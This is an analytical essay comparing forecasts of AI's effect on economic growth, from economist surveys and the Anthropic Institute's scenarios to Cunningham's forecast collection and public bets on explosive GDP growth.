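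The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth implies that firms will adopt AI so slowly that, two decades after it becomes better than people at most tasks, they will be automating little faster than they have since 1950. If the population grows by 0.3% a year, the forecast is equivalent to growth of about 3.2% per person. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, machines would then be taking over about 1.9% of people's remaining tasks each year, or 2.5% if the unexplained drag on past growth continues. The rate since 1950 has been 1.7%.

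However, the survey could have missed forecasts of a boom, because it covered growth in 2025–29, mostly before the rapid scenario's abilities arrive, and in 2045–49, but not in the 15 years between. An economist who expected 8% growth throughout the 2030s could have given the same answers as one who expected no boom. The income forecasts suggest that few economists expected such a boom. They put median household income in 2050 at $100,000 with rapid progress and about $93,000 overall, a 7% gap. A large boom would fit those figures only if most of the gains went to richer households.

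### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree about growth mainly because they expect the same AI to have different effects, rather than because they expect different AI. In their breakdown of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2025–29, about 84% is individual economists' own uncertainty, 16.1% is disagreement about growth given the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% is disagreement about which scenario will happen. The split for 2045–49 is almost the same.

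The 0.3% is small partly because these economists think AI matters little for growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, the same move raises expected growth by almost 4 points. The probability of rapid progress could therefore matter a great deal in a disagreement between an economist and an AI company's chief executive, even though it hardly matters among the economists.

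The method also groups the slow and moderate scenarios together, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. Economists' median forecasts are 2.0% growth in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, a range that changes expected growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is small compared with the spread within the rapid scenario, where the middle half of growth forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%. The main result probably holds, but the true ratio is less lopsided than 16.1 to 0.3.

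### Cunningham's collection of forecasts

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to growth, including those from banks, official bodies, academics and GATE, Epoch AI's model of investment and automation.

| Forecast | Listed effect on yearly growth | What the figure measures |
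|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points | American TFP |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 points | American productivity and GDP |
| International Monetary Fund, 2025 | 0.2 points | European productivity |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 points | Labour productivity in the G7 countries most exposed to AI |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points | American labour productivity |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 points | Output, including faster innovation |
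| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 points | Total growth if AI automates everything within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | 30 points | Total growth of world output by 2035 |

The spread overstates the disagreement. The bottom two figures are total growth rates, so the additions to growth are about 16 and 27 points. Both also follow from model assumptions that the modelers may not expect to hold. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he does not predict 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years. At the other end, Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect only 20% of tasks. Cunningham's conclusion fits these models because each is built on a different assumption about AI. But when Karger and colleagues asked people to assume the same AI, most of the disagreement remained.

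Cunningham sorts forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists", but Korinek, an economist, also forecasts high growth. Some insiders expect very fast growth. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece, cites Amodei's 10–15% and Elon Musk's forecast that AI will double American growth to more than 4% next year. Its author calls this an illusion and argues that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by "only 20 percent". But a 20% rise over ten years adds 1.8 points a year to growth, which is more than most of the economists in the table expect.

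### How the Anthropic Institute gets from AI progress to GDP

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, follow three scenarios to 2030 with a single model. Its authors published it through the Anthropic Institute, and they attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They use a task model with σ set at 0.5 and choose how five things change over time:

1. how many tasks AI can affect;
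2. how widely firms use it for those tasks;
3. how much it raises productivity each time;
4. how often it replaces workers instead of helping them;
5. how many new tasks for people appear for each one automated.

The first three multiply, like the inputs to Acemoglu's formula, which is why the scenarios produce such different results. Doubling all three makes the cost saving about eight times as large. The same saving adds much more to yearly growth if it arrives over two years instead of ten.

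| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The growth rates come from the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages are 34% higher.

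The 15% rate is for the last year, when the change is fastest. A 32% gain spread evenly over four years would add only about 7 points a year, but almost all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027. Very little of the acceleration comes from AI doing research, which raises labour productivity by well under 1% in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot produce a singularity, because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Without that feedback, growth would slow again once AI had spread through cognitive work, unless robots then took over physical tasks, which the model also omits. A self-improving AI could affect the results only if the modellers assumed faster progress in the five inputs.

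Most of the extra output in the extreme scenario must come from extra capital, since TFP rises by only 13.4%. If capital earns about half of income and unemployment reduces the number of people working by 8%, the capital stock in 2030 must be roughly 50% larger than it would have been without AI. The extra capital is worth about a year and a half of national output. To build it in four years, Americans would have to invest more than a third of output each year on top of the 20% or so they already invest, unless chips became far cheaper or other countries supplied the money. The model does not include people's decisions about saving, so it does not test whether this much investment is possible. Firms would also need customers, and the Bennett School article criticizes studies of AI's productivity for seldom considering what people will want the extra output for.

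Forecasts by economists in the Karger survey imply that rapid AI progress would raise GDP by about 25% by 2050. The extreme scenario has a larger gain by 2030. Different assumptions about adoption explain much of the gap. The economists think people would use AI in a quarter of their working hours in 2030, whereas the scenario has AI doing nearly half of cognitive work by itself. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it".

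### Do the two sides start from different beliefs about history?

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two sides differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady 2% growth will find a radical break in history very unlikely, while someone who starts from the acceleration of the past 10,000 years will think another one quite possible. The article's author is sceptical that artificial general intelligence would bring such a break.

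People who agree on how to read new evidence can still disagree widely if they started with different probabilities. Suppose one person gives an explosion a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming. The first should raise their estimate to about 9% and the second to about 91%.

Several results from the Karger survey fit this explanation. Even when economists and AI experts assume the same rapid progress, their median forecasts for 2045–49 differ by 1.8 points. Economists often justified their forecasts with historical growth rates and earlier technologies. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

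Two surveys of the American public also imply different growth rates. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. Using the median answers, their model put GDP in 2030 about 8% higher than it would be without AI. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, that means about 4% a year for four years. Karger and colleagues asked the public to forecast growth directly and got 2.4%. People may rely on past growth when they forecast GDP but not when they forecast AI's abilities, use and benefits. The model could also be overstating the growth that reasonable answers imply, and the surveys used different samples.

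The explanation works less well if it treats economists and AI experts as opposing camps. The middle half of economists' forecasts for 2025–29 under rapid progress spans 1.6 points, four times the gap between the two groups' medians. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* argues that the divide mostly disappears once both sides have to give numbers. That is true of the overall forecasts for this decade, but Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme views.

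Coey instead attributes the disagreement to weak links, which could also lead people to forecast different growth from the same AI, although the economists mentioned slow adoption more often. The survey results don't show how much beliefs about history matter, because nobody asked respondents which period they had in mind and everyone saw a chart of recent growth. A better test would show half the respondents US output over the past 40 years and the other half world output over the past 10,000. If beliefs about history drive the forecasts, the second group should predict faster growth under the same AI scenario.

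### What the forecasters have at stake

Anthropic would benefit if investors and governments expected AI to transform the economy, and two of the people behind its scenarios have prominent careers outside the company. Jones is on leave from Stanford to work there, and Korinek holds posts at both the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute. A disclaimer in his slides for a Bank of England talk, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), says the views are his own. The scenarios are not simply advertising, since mass unemployment among office workers is an awkward thing for an AI company to predict. Readers can also change the assumptions in an online version, which Anthropic introduces in *What will our economic future look like?*

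Such ties are becoming harder to avoid. Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* reports that the study of AI's economic effects is moving away from universities, where few economists have taken it up. Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the review of explosive growth with Erdil, is now chief executive of Mechanize, which he co-founded, according to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. Academic economists also have reputations to protect, especially those who have spent years explaining why growth is steady.

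Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report on explosive growth, funded the Karger survey. The survey still found little support for explosive growth, which is some reassurance that the funder didn't bias the results. The experts surveyed earned $60 or $100 an hour and could win prizes for the best written explanations, but no prize depended on whether a forecast came true.

### Bets on explosive growth

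Moll, who argues jointly with Imas that double-digit growth depends on five doubtful assumptions, has bet his own money against explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that he and four others agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. A rebound from a recession does not count, as under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, and the population excludes AI workers.

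MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and across all five people the stakes are $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The surveyed economists would presumably side with Moll, because they gave rapid AI progress by 2030 only a 14% chance and expected growth well below 15% even if it happened.

The odds are only a rough guide to what the bettors believe. As with interest rates, an extra dollar matters less in futures where people are rich, so a selfish bettor on fast growth should want better odds than the probability alone would justify. For the same reason, Moll could accept the bet even if he thought the chance was slightly above 20%. The problem affects MacAskill less, since any winnings go to charities working on AI safety and other large risks.

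Even growth at the rate in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario might not clearly settle the bet. The scenario has total GDP growing by 15.4%, or 14.8% per person if the population grows by 0.5%. That falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the range in which the bettors have agreed to wait for the government's third estimate of the quarter.

A win for the fast-growth side would refute forecasts like Acemoglu's if AI caused the growth, but it would not show that the growth would last. American GDP grew by 17% or more in each year from 1941 to 1943, as the country mobilised for the Second World War, and then growth returned to normal. To distinguish a temporary burst from the start of an economic singularity, economists would need to see whether growth stayed high after the data centres were built and whether total factor productivity had also risen.

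A win for Moll and Ho would be even less decisive. They would still win the bet if income per person grew 14% a year from 2027 to 2033, which would multiply it by 2.5. Their win would be strong evidence against explosive growth within a few years, but it would not rule out models in which growth jumps later. If they win, someone who now gives explosive growth a 20% chance by 2033 and a 30% chance after that should lower the total from 50% to about 38%.

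An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders allows more time for a late jump in output. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, it runs to January 2043, and Barnett wins if world output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak, the same test that Erdil and Besiroglu use. A similar jump in world energy consumption would also count, so he could win before the extra output appears in GDP.
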